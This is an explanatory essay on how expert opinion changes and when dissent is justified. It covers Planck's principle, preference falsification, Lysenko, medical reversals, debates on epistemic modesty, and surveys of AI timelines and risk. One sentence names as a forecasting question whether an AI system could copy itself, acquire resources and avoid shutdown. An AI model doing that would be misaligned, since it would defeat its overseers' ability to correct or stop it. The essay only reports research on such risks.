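Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this in 2019. They compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar areas whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published much less in the area, while researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

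The three economists found little sign that the stars had kept rivals out by controlling journals or grants. Outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge them. Retirements, unlike early deaths, are easy to predict, so an observer might expect a field to open up when its leading figure leaves. But the study counted papers and citations, so it can't show whether anyone's credence in a particular claim changed. Citations also come from the field itself, so they are only weak evidence that the new direction was more correct.

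Age may matter less than Planck supposed. In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues studied how quickly British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution after 1859. Younger scientists accepted it somewhat sooner, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation.

Where age does matter, average opinion can shift by a large and predictable amount without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a field has 60 older members who give a claim a 10% probability and 40 younger members who give it 40%. The mean is 22%. If 40 of the older members retire and their replacements agree with the younger members, the mean rises to 34%.

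A dissenter who forecast this rise would be right, but he would learn nothing new from the forecast, because today's 22% already includes the younger members' opinion. He can give them more weight now if he has evidence that they are better judges, perhaps because they learned a technique their elders never mastered. Their opponents' retirement is not such evidence. The younger group's 40% could be due to a persuasive textbook, and the generation after them may be back at 10%.

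### Concealed opinion

The opinions experts state publicly can also change because people begin to say what they already thought. The economist Timur Kuran calls the earlier silence preference falsification, meaning that people misrepresent their views because they would lose friends, promotion or safety if they were honest. How much they would lose depends on how many others are speaking out, so each person has a threshold number of open dissenters they need to see before joining in.

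Small differences in these thresholds can have large effects. Suppose ten experts all privately reject the official view. One will say so regardless, two will speak once two colleagues have, and the other seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine colleagues respectively to speak first. Only the first expert speaks, so the field appears to be 90% in favour of a view that no one in it believes. But if one of the two experts who needed two colleagues needs only one, she becomes the second to speak. The other then becomes the third, and the rest follow one by one until all ten have spoken.

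Kuran used this model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including people who took part in them. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, a polling institute asked East Germans whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. 5% said yes, 18% said they had expected it but not so fast, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. If people can't foresee a shift they will take part in, an outsider who claims to foresee one among experts should have unusually good information.

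An anonymous survey could provide evidence of what experts privately think. When experts give a claim a 10% probability in public and 40% in confidence, an outsider has good reason to prefer the 40%, because it is closer to what they conclude from their evidence. He needn't predict whether or when they will speak publicly. Without a survey or something like it, his position is weak, because advocates of almost any unpopular view can say that many experts privately agree with them, and the experts' silence fits that claim just as well as it fits ordinary disagreement.

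A wave of public conversions is also poor evidence once it is under way. Kuran pointed out that after a revolution, people who had been content with the old government begin to pretend they always opposed it. Similarly, the last few experts to join a new consensus may be hiding their doubts about it, and an outsider who counts each of them as an independent judge will be too confident.

### Politics, funding and fashion

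Soviet biology moved away from the truth and back again within about twenty years. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with strong political support, denied that genes exist and taught that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Many Soviet geneticists opposed him, and the most eminent, Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, at a meeting of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited himself. Several of his opponents recanted before the meeting closed. Universities dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching standard genetics.

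After the meeting, anyone who understood Soviet politics could have predicted what nearly every Soviet biologist would be teaching a year later. An outsider who followed the rule of deferring to later experts would therefore have had to give up genetics in 1948. But the biologists would have recanted whether or not genes existed, so their change of opinion was not evidence about whether genes exist.

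The return to genetics also began with a political change. Lysenko lost his protection when Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and he lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics the following year. Soviet universities resumed teaching genetics. Soviet biologists' later opinion deserved trust because it agreed with what biologists elsewhere had been finding without pressure from the party.

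This suggests a test for milder cases, in which a fashionable method or a large new grant programme moves opinion. The outsider can check whether experts who aren't under the same pressure are changing their minds in the same direction. If pharmacologists who take money from a drug's manufacturer have grown more enthusiastic about the drug, and the views of those who don't haven't changed, he should discount most of the shift. If everyone in a field depends on the same funder, he can't make this comparison and should trust the trend less.

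### How often established views are overturned

Dissenters often point to famous cases in which the experts were wrong. How much such cases prove depends on how often established views fail when tested. In 2013 the physician Vinay Prasad and colleagues published a count of such failures in medicine. They read every original research article published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established medical practice.

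| Result of the test | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the practice | 146 | 40% |
| Upheld the practice | 138 | 38% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

One practice that failed was giving women hormones after menopause to prevent chronic illnesses such as heart disease. Many doctors had recommended it based on non-randomized studies.

The 40% figure doesn't apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers rarely spend years testing a treatment that nobody doubts, and a leading journal is more likely to publish a surprising result. If researchers had tested only the most doubtful tenth of established practices, and all the others were sound, the overall share of bad ones would be 4%. The figure is most useful to someone who learns that a large trial of an established practice has just begun. Unless they know more about the treatment, they should take seriously the possibility that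 the practice will fail. The figure doesn't show how quickly doctors gave up the practices that failed.

Famous vindications are a much worse guide than a count of this kind, because people remember dissenters for having been right. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 people who reject an expert consensus are correct, and that historians write about 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 980. Three-quarters of the dissenters in history books would then have been right, compared with 2% of all dissenters. Any large difference in how well people remember the two groups has the same effect.

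The remembered cases also tend not to involve predicted shifts in opinion. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime in 1847, and the death rate among the mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. He had strong evidence about handwashing and didn't need to predict what doctors would later believe. Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Geologists accepted a version of this in the 1960s, more than thirty years after his death, largely because of magnetic measurements of the sea floor that no one could have made in his lifetime. His critics were right that the forces he proposed were far too weak to move continents, and an outsider in 1925 could not have known that they would turn out to be wrong about drift itself.

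### Ranking the causes

A cause supports early dissent to the extent that an outsider can predict which way it will move expert opinion and expect that shift to reflect evidence. By this standard, the causes rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

1. Slow endorsement of published evidence. The outsider can examine the evidence himself and explain why the experts have not yet used it. If it resembles the pooled medical trials, he should still expect to be wrong about a third of the time.
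2. Concealed opinion, if someone has measured it anonymously. Unmeasured, it belongs near the bottom of the list.
3. Caution in official assessments. An outsider can sometimes identify the direction of the pressure, but the climate panel's estimates moved both ways.
4. Anchoring on published values. The eventual correction is evidence-driven, but outsiders can seldom tell its direction, so they should usually widen their margin of error and leave their best estimate alone.
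5. Turnover of people. The direction may be very easy to predict from a survey that records age, but a change in who holds the jobs is not in itself evidence about the subject.
6. Politics, funding and fashion. These can produce the most predictable shifts of all, and an outsider should normally ignore them.

The order of the middle items is debatable. Someone who had worked with radar in 1944 would put anchoring first, because he knew which way the accepted value for the speed of light had to move. In the two strongest cases, the outsider could make the same argument without predicting that expert opinion will shift. He could cite the trials that textbook authors have overlooked, or the survey in which experts answered anonymously. If he is right about that evidence, his case for dissent is just as good even if the consensus never moves.

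## Forecasting what experts would conclude from your evidence

An outsider who has found some neglected trials can forecast that cardiologists would change their minds if they read those trials. Because the forecast is conditional, he doesn't have to predict when they will read them, and he can be right even if they never do. But he still has to guess how they would react, and he will be tempted to assume that they would react as he did.

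Suppose architectural historians think there is a 10% chance that a village church tower dates from before 1400. A woman who lives nearby finds a page of parish accounts from 1392 that records repairs to a tower. She thinks she would be nine times as likely to find such a page if the present tower is that old as if it isn't. Taken at face value, the page raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. Should she accept that figure?

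### Two rules for people with evidence of their own

In *Common sense as a prior*, Beckstead (2013) recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. Following this rule means adopting other people's standards for weighing evidence, which may lead you away from their current opinions. For example, a woman who finds a page that historians haven't read can disagree with all of them, provided that careful people would agree with her once they had read it.

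Beckstead wants to identify these people by signs that many others would accept, such as academic or business success, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. His rough suggestion is the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or equivalent. They don't need to know anything about church towers, since they would usually defer to specialists. He expects them to defer almost completely to physicists about physics, only partly to economists about economics, and even less to philosophers about philosophy.

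Lewis says someone with private evidence should forecast what the relevant experts would think if they had it, discount that forecast, and adopt the result. This applies the rule of deferring to later experts to hypothetical experts who have seen the evidence.

### Why the forecast needs a discount

In settling on 50%, the woman assumes that the historians have never seen the page and would read it as she does. Lewis points out that experts may know about a piece of evidence but think it too weak to discuss. It may also be in a journal the outsider hasn't read, or have no bearing on the question. He thinks most people who believe they have new evidence against a consensus are wrong about it, and that people generally give their pet arguments too much weight.

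She can allow for this by listing what might happen if she sent the historians the page.

| What she might learn | Probability | Historians' credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| They know the page, and it refers to an earlier tower | 50% | 10% |
| It is new to them, but weaker evidence than she thought | 35% | 14% |
| It is new to them, and as strong as she thought | 15% | 50% |

Her credence today should therefore be the expected value, about 17%. That is well above the consensus but much closer to it than to her own first reading of the page.

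Beckstead gives a different reason for a similar discount. He thinks some clever people become very good at building arguments without becoming good at finding the truth, so their confidence in an argument is weak evidence of how anyone else would judge it.

The discount should be largest for arguments that experts can hardly have missed. Lewis's example is a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must hurt low-paid workers, because firms will fire anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. A survey of 38 leading economists found them about evenly divided on whether a higher minimum would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Since they have all taken introductory economics, the student should expect that showing them the argument wouldn't change their minds, and conclude that they know something he doesn't.

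An outsider can often find out what experts know before predicting how they would react to his evidence. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Lewis's essay, suggests that anyone persuaded by one camp of physicists should also read the other camps and check whether they claim to know things the reader doesn't understand. Physicists who study the foundations of quantum mechanics mostly know one another's arguments and publish replies, so an outsider can look up what they say about the argument he finds most convincing.

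### Publishing the evidence and watching

Both writers would rather see the experts' reaction than rely on a forecast of it. Beckstead would test a view by trying to convince a broad coalition of impressive people by honest means. Whether they come to agree probably shows whether their standards support the view.

He rejects the excuse that the experts are too biased for the test to be fair. In his experience, people readily admit to a real bias once someone shows it to them. One example is scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a problem that affects two thousand people as about one that affects two hundred thousand.

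Lewis's test is to publish and see whether the experts move. If the historians go to about 50%, the woman was right about the page. If they go to 12%, she should lower her opinion of it and remember the episode the next time she finds something. After enough such episodes, she could calculate how much to discount her predictions instead of guessing. If she had predicted 100 points of movement across earlier cases and seen only 20, she should expect the historians to move 8 points this time instead of the 40 her own reading of the page predicts, which would put her at 18%.

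If historians respond poorly, she may want to say that they can't follow her reasoning or dislike amateurs, but she could say the same if the page were worthless. Lewis calls such explanations suspiciously self-serving.

### Paying an expert to read the case

Publishing a contrarian's case doesn't test it if no expert reads it. Lewis credits Pablo Stafforini, a researcher and writer, with a way around this. The contrarian and a sceptic agree to hire an expert to read the case. If the expert's opinion moves significantly in the contrarian's favour, the sceptic pays the fee. Otherwise, the contrarian pays it.

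Suppose a qualified reader charges $500 to judge the argument, and the loser of the bet pays. A contrarian who thinks she has an 80% chance of winning expects to pay $100 on average. A sceptic who gives her a 10% chance expects to pay $50. Both would rather bet than split the fee and pay $250 each, and both learn what a qualified reader makes of the argument. If the contrarian says any expert would be convinced but won't accept these terms, she probably doesn't believe her own forecast.

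The woman with the parish accounts should decline the bet at these stakes, because she sees only a 15% chance of a large change. This is consistent with her 17%, since a small departure from the consensus can rest on evidence that will probably turn out to be weak. She would need longer odds to take the bet.

The two sides would have to agree beforehand on the expert and on what counts as a significant change, and record her credence before she starts reading. One reader may be unusually stubborn or unusually polite, so several would be better. An expert who has read only one side may also be more impressed than she will be after hearing the reply.

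*A Philosophical Bet* makes a similar proposal in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had said that a better education in hard science would make it seem less obviously wrong that a computer simulation of a brain could be conscious. Its author doubted that more scientific detail would change his mind and offered to bet on it. This version is weaker because the reader has money on the outcome and can win by refusing to be persuaded, whereas Stafforini's expert gets the same fee either way.

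*Bet Payoff 1: OpenPhil/MIRI Grant Increase* records a bet that Lewis himself made about whether informed people would change their minds. He bet that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization, would not report more confidence in the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He lost after Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support for MIRI in 2017. Part of the reason for the increase was that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had read MIRI's work on logical induction and reviewed it very favourably. This is only one case, but it is one in which an outside expert read unorthodox work and was impressed.

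### Experts who have seen the evidence already

When most experts reject a view, they may have studied the case for it and found it unconvincing, or they may never have come across it. The comments on Lewis's essay include a dispute over which explanation applies to MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. A defender of the work argued that ideas can take decades to spread from one field to another. Lewis replied that several academic decision theorists had attended MIRI's workshops or seen its papers, and that their opinions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. The defender answered that much clearer papers had only just come out.

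Both accounts predict that most decision theorists will reject the view, but they make different predictions about those who have read the best statement of it. These readers are the people to ask, because their opinions show what the others would probably think if they read it too. They aren't a perfect sample, since people who accept an invitation to a workshop may already have been sympathetic.

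Lewis suggests a similar check for a question on which two groups of experts disagree. In the early 1940s, most specialists in explosives would have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one was possible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was. An outsider who couldn't follow the physics could still ask which group changed its mind after talking to the other, and could note that the American government had heard from both and was paying for the bomb.

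### Experts who will not listen, or will not say

Some people refuse to consider a case. Beckstead admits his test works badly for religion and politics, where he thinks people don't try very hard to be accurate. He doesn't want to conclude that atheists should defer to the religious majority, so he looks for other signs of what careful people would think. For example, only 7% of members of the US National Academy of Sciences who answered a 1998 survey believed in God, and in his experience believers become atheists more often than atheists become believers. He concedes that such points feel "uncomfortably close to lousy contrarian excuses".

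If experts won't read the outsider's evidence, his forecast of what they would conclude from it remains untested, and the same discount still applies to it.

Experts can also listen to your evidence and keep their real opinion to themselves. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Beckstead's post. The companies behind Blu-ray discs paid several million dollars for a copy-protection system called BD+, presumably after asking independent consultants about it. One analyst expected it to last ten years. By Wei Dai's account, it lasted about a month after the first discs using it went on sale. He suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless. The firm that sold BD+ had no reason to mention this, and the independent consultants would have been embarrassed to admit that it was probably easy to break but they couldn't break it themselves.

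Wei Dai proposes asking how likely one would be to hear the same advice if it were wrong. If consultants would approve a secure system 95% of the time and an insecure one 90% of the time, their approval should raise an executive's confidence that the system is secure only from 50% to 51%. He warns that this reasoning makes expert opinion very easy to explain away. The executive can avoid this by estimating both approval rates before hearing the consultants' opinion.

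### Winning the argument

If the world's cleverest creationist debated an ordinary high-school student who believes in evolution, the creationist would win easily. Beckstead thinks the student should hardly change his mind, because the student knows that someone could beat him whichever side he argued. The creationist would win whether or not species evolved, so his victory is little evidence about evolution. The beliefs of the most trustworthy people are much better evidence.

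A person who regularly wins arguments may be in the creationist's position without knowing it, so Beckstead distinguishes beating people in an argument from convincing them. Both sides often think they have won a debate, but it is usually clear whether anybody has changed their mind. Who is convinced also matters. A biologist would know the standard replies, so the creationist would find it much harder to convince her without a good argument. Conditional forecasts should therefore be about people who know the replies.

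### The cost of waiting

Modesty is slow, as Lewis concedes, but the conditional rule removes some of the delay. The woman can go from 10% to 17% on the day she finds the page, and she needs to wait for the historians only if she wants to know whether to go further.

She can also act on an idea she thinks is probably wrong. Beckstead is willing to back a few ideas that nobody else accepts, if they could do a lot of good, would take little to try, and will soon prove right or wrong. The economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, argues for his own theory of the economy because the profession needs people to explore different theories. But he thinks that if he became dictator, he should carry out the policy that most economists favour. Lewis adds that how long to wait depends on the decision. It may be sensible to wait before making a large, irreversible choice, such as a career, even after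 one's credences favour it, but to act early on a new moral concern as a precaution.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the discount as a general rule. He argues that probability theory requires a person to use all her evidence when judging her own accuracy. She may know that she has studied particular errors, practised avoiding them and kept a record of her results. In his view, modest people instead ask how accurate someone is likely to be if all we know is that he trusts his own reasoning, and the answer is discouraging because cranks trust theirs too.

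He illustrates this with dreams. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers usually think they are awake. If your only evidence were that you think you are awake, you would have to put the chance that you are asleep at roughly one in three. You can do better because when you are awake you have evidence that a dreamer lacks, even though the dreamer might claim to have it. Similarly, he argues, a careful person's reasons don't get worse just because a crank can repeat her words.

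Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once disagreed with his colleague Anna Salamon about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't get back). She wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. He spent about two months helping to write a careful script, which failed when someone tried it. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became reluctant to disagree with her. If he had deferred to whoever had the better public reputation, he would have trusted himself, because his record was more impressive at the time.

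He also accuses modest people of being selective. If they averaged their opinions with everyone else's, he argues, they would believe in God, as most people do. Lewis accepts much of this. He gives theism a credence of about 10%, arguing that believers mostly copied their belief from one another and that better-informed people are more often atheists, though some very thoughtful people believe. But these adjustments require judgement, and Yudkowsky argues that someone who may use judgement there may also use it elsewhere.

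He worried in a comment on Beckstead's post that people would choose their elite after seeing which group gave the right answer. Beckstead replied that people should generally choose their criteria in advance and not add new ones to get the answer they want.

Track records are the fairest way to settle how large the discount should be. Shulman thinks that Yudkowsky has had some striking successes but that he overestimates how often institutions are dysfunctional. Lewis credits the community around Yudkowsky with one big success, on AI, and little else. Forecasting tournaments have identified superforecasters, people who beat the average year after year, so a person can have good evidence that her judgement is unusually accurate. But a careful average of many forecasts still beats almost every individual forecaster. Someone with a superforecaster's record can reasonably apply a smaller discount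 than someone without one.

### What happened when people heard the other side on AI risk

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people who disagreed about AI risk to study each other's arguments. Its first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could earn money by persuading others.

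In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), the median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median AI expert's was 3%. Few participants had changed their minds much, even among the most active.

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive version, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read and discussed each other's reasons for eight weeks in 2023. The table gives each group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

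| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Anyone on either side who had predicted that the other side would be persuaded once they saw the arguments would have been badly wrong.

This doesn't show that either side's arguments were bad. Many participants had met the main arguments before, so they may have heard little that was new to them. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that neither misunderstanding nor lack of effort explained most of the gap, and that deeper differences in outlook probably did. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what prominent optimists and pessimists said about AI on a popular podcast, supports part of this. It found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions rather than values. Such disagreements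 should shrink as predictions come true or fail, even if discussion doesn't shrink them.

The participants in the 2023 study therefore looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the two groups' views closer. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

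Each side can expect the answer to such a question to move the other side towards it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerned group has a credence of 20% and sees a 40% chance of a "yes". Its credence would rise to 32% after a "yes" and fall to 12% after a "no". A sceptical group has a credence of 1% and sees a 10% chance of a "yes". Its credence would rise to 5.5% after a "yes" and fall to 0.5% after a "no". Each group expects the other's credence to change on average but not its own. The concerned group expects the sceptics to average 0.4 × 5.5% + 0.6 × 0.5%, or 2.5%, and the sceptics expect the concerned group to average 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 12%, or 14%. Each group could announce that it expects its opponents to move closer to its view on average, and neither announcement would give an outsider a reason to prefer one side.

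The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. So part of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous may have been about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would have to be to count.

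In 2025 the institute checked the short-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. For example, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of progress. But across the tournament's short-term questions, people who were more worried about extinction were as accurate as those who were less worried, so the results gave neither camp much reason to adopt the other's estimate of the risk.

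## How expert opinion on AI has moved

The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's study barely changed their views after eight weeks of reading each other's arguments. Over several years, though, expert opinion on AI has changed a good deal, and early dissenters often extrapolate from that change.

Timelines, capability forecasts and risk estimates need to be considered separately. A timeline is a predicted date for some form of general AI. A capability forecast concerns a narrower result, such as a score on a particular test by next June. A risk estimate is a probability of serious harm. A researcher can bring her timeline forward by ten years without becoming more worried about risk, or the reverse. Survey results can also change over time when nobody has changed their mind, because the organizers invited different people or asked a different question.

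### When researchers expect human-level AI

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026.

The survey's main question is when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second question is when machines could fully automate every occupation.

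| Round | Respondents | 50% year for high-level machine intelligence | 50% year for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the third column come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) gives the change between 2022 and 2023 as 13 years, which puts the 2022 figure at 2060. The first entry in the last column comes from the paper on the 2016 round, which put full automation about 120 years away.

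Between 2016 and 2022, researchers moved their date for machine intelligence a year or two earlier and their date for full automation nearly thirty years later. Both dates have since moved earlier, but they are still 56 years apart, although it is hard to see which occupation would be left once machines did every task better and more cheaply. The survey team says it doesn't know why the gap is so large. The gap is about three times the total change in the machine intelligence date since 2016, so "2042", when quoted as the experts' view, reflects the wording of the question as well as the experts' opinions.

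As explained earlier, a rational person's median date will tend to slip later while nothing happens. These dates moved earlier, so that drift can't explain the change. Either the respondents learned something about AI, or the group of respondents changed.

The survey's respondents change from round to round because each round invites people who have published recently, and in 2023 the organizers widened the pool from two conferences to six venues. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates, but their check doesn't cover who gets invited. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio says researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. If those researchers expect general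 AI sooner than academics do, the published series understates how far opinion has moved.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, raises the opposite worry, that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. That bias could make every predicted date too early without changing the trend, provided it was equally strong in each round.

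An older poll makes the trend look less steady. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of even odds by about 2040 to 2050 that machines could do most jobs as well as a typical person. A short version was published in 2014, so its respondents gave roughly the same dates a decade ago that AI Impacts' respondents give now. The poll set a lower bar than AI Impacts does and surveyed different groups, but a chart of all these surveys would show the date moving later, to 2061, and then earlier again.

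### How researchers rate the danger

AI Impacts also asks how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The median can double from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their answers, because people usually answer such questions in round numbers and few pick anything between those two. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more, the median will be about 5%, and if 51% do, it will be 10%. In 2024 the share was 51% across three wordings of the question. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) quotes the survey paper as saying that the 2023 share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording. So the median doubled after a net shift of at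 most a tenth of the respondents, and perhaps far fewer.

Wording alone can also change survey results. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2023 survey asked four different questions about extinction-like outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

Estimates of AI risk have not changed in step with the expected date of machine intelligence. In 2016 and 2022, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was still 5% in 2023, after the expected date had moved 12 years closer. It rose in 2024, when the date moved by only five years.

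Researchers still disagreed about what to do after the median rose. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and 3% named existential risk. That is compatible with a median of 10%, because people can give a disaster a one in ten chance and still worry more about something else.

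Calling any of these medians a consensus would be misleading. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. He put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers had a median of 10% and were mostly between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Someone who asks a chatbot how large the risk is may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

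Several newer polls look like further points in the series, but they can't be added to it:

- In late 2025 a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. As IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains, losses of over $100 billion were enough to count as one.
- In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. By the figures in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far less than doing every task better and more cheaply.
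- A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one university said 60% to 80%, others thought the risk low, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

Researchers may have come to expect AGI sooner, but comparing the Cybernews poll with AI Impacts' estimate of 2042 can't show this. The comparison only makes it look as if their forecasts moved more than ten years earlier in under two years.

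### The same people, nine months apart

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel that surveys the same people repeatedly to see whether their views on AI change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who replied to the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

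Opinion did move, but most people's answers changed little. While 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than a level (about 40 people) and 11% moved down by more than a level (about 29). The rise in the averages therefore reflects a minority who moved a long way in both directions, slightly more of them up than down, rather than a small shift across the whole profession.

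The institute also asked about AGI for the first time in the spring of 2026, so there is no earlier round to compare. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

The 2050 date excludes the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century, so it is later than 2050 that the overall chance reaches 50%, though many readers will take 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5% point of the conditional distribution (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057.

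The question's wording also makes it one of the few direct forecasts of a shift in expert opinion about AI, because it is about what the panel will come to believe. Such forecasts are easy to misreport. The institute's first report presented an answer of this kind as an ordinary probability, a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. After readers objected, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say, in 2030, that progress has been closest to the rapid scenario (see the updates under *Introducing LEAP*).

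### Risk estimates that moved apart

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about AI catastrophes in two projects, its 2022 tournament and the ninth wave of its panel (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) in late spring 2026. Both asked for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The 2022 question required the deaths to occur within five years, as the institute's research director explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The 2026 medians below appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

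| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

On these figures, the experts became less than half as worried about the rest of the century. Over the same period, AI improved greatly and the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys became, if anything, more worried. The superforecasters became slightly more worried, and their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold even though half the time until then had passed.

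The most likely reason the experts' estimates fell is that the two panels consisted of different experts. Those in 2022 had volunteered for a long tournament about threats to humanity, and such people may well be more alarmed than average. The 2026 panel was broader and included economists and people from industry. Superforecasters qualify by their forecasting record on any subject, so a change in their estimates is a little more likely to reflect a change of mind. Their estimates rose tenfold, but the increase was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

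Experts' risk estimates can also stay fairly flat while their timelines shorten, because many experts think the risk depends only partly on speed. When the institute told panellists to assume rapid progress, both groups' probabilities of catastrophe roughly doubled. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 5% overall and 10% if progress is rapid, and thinks rapid progress is 25% likely. Her estimate for slower progress must then be about 3.3%. If she doubles her probability of rapid progress to 50%, her overall estimate rises by only a third, to about 6.7% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 3.3%).

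### Forecasters who turned round twice

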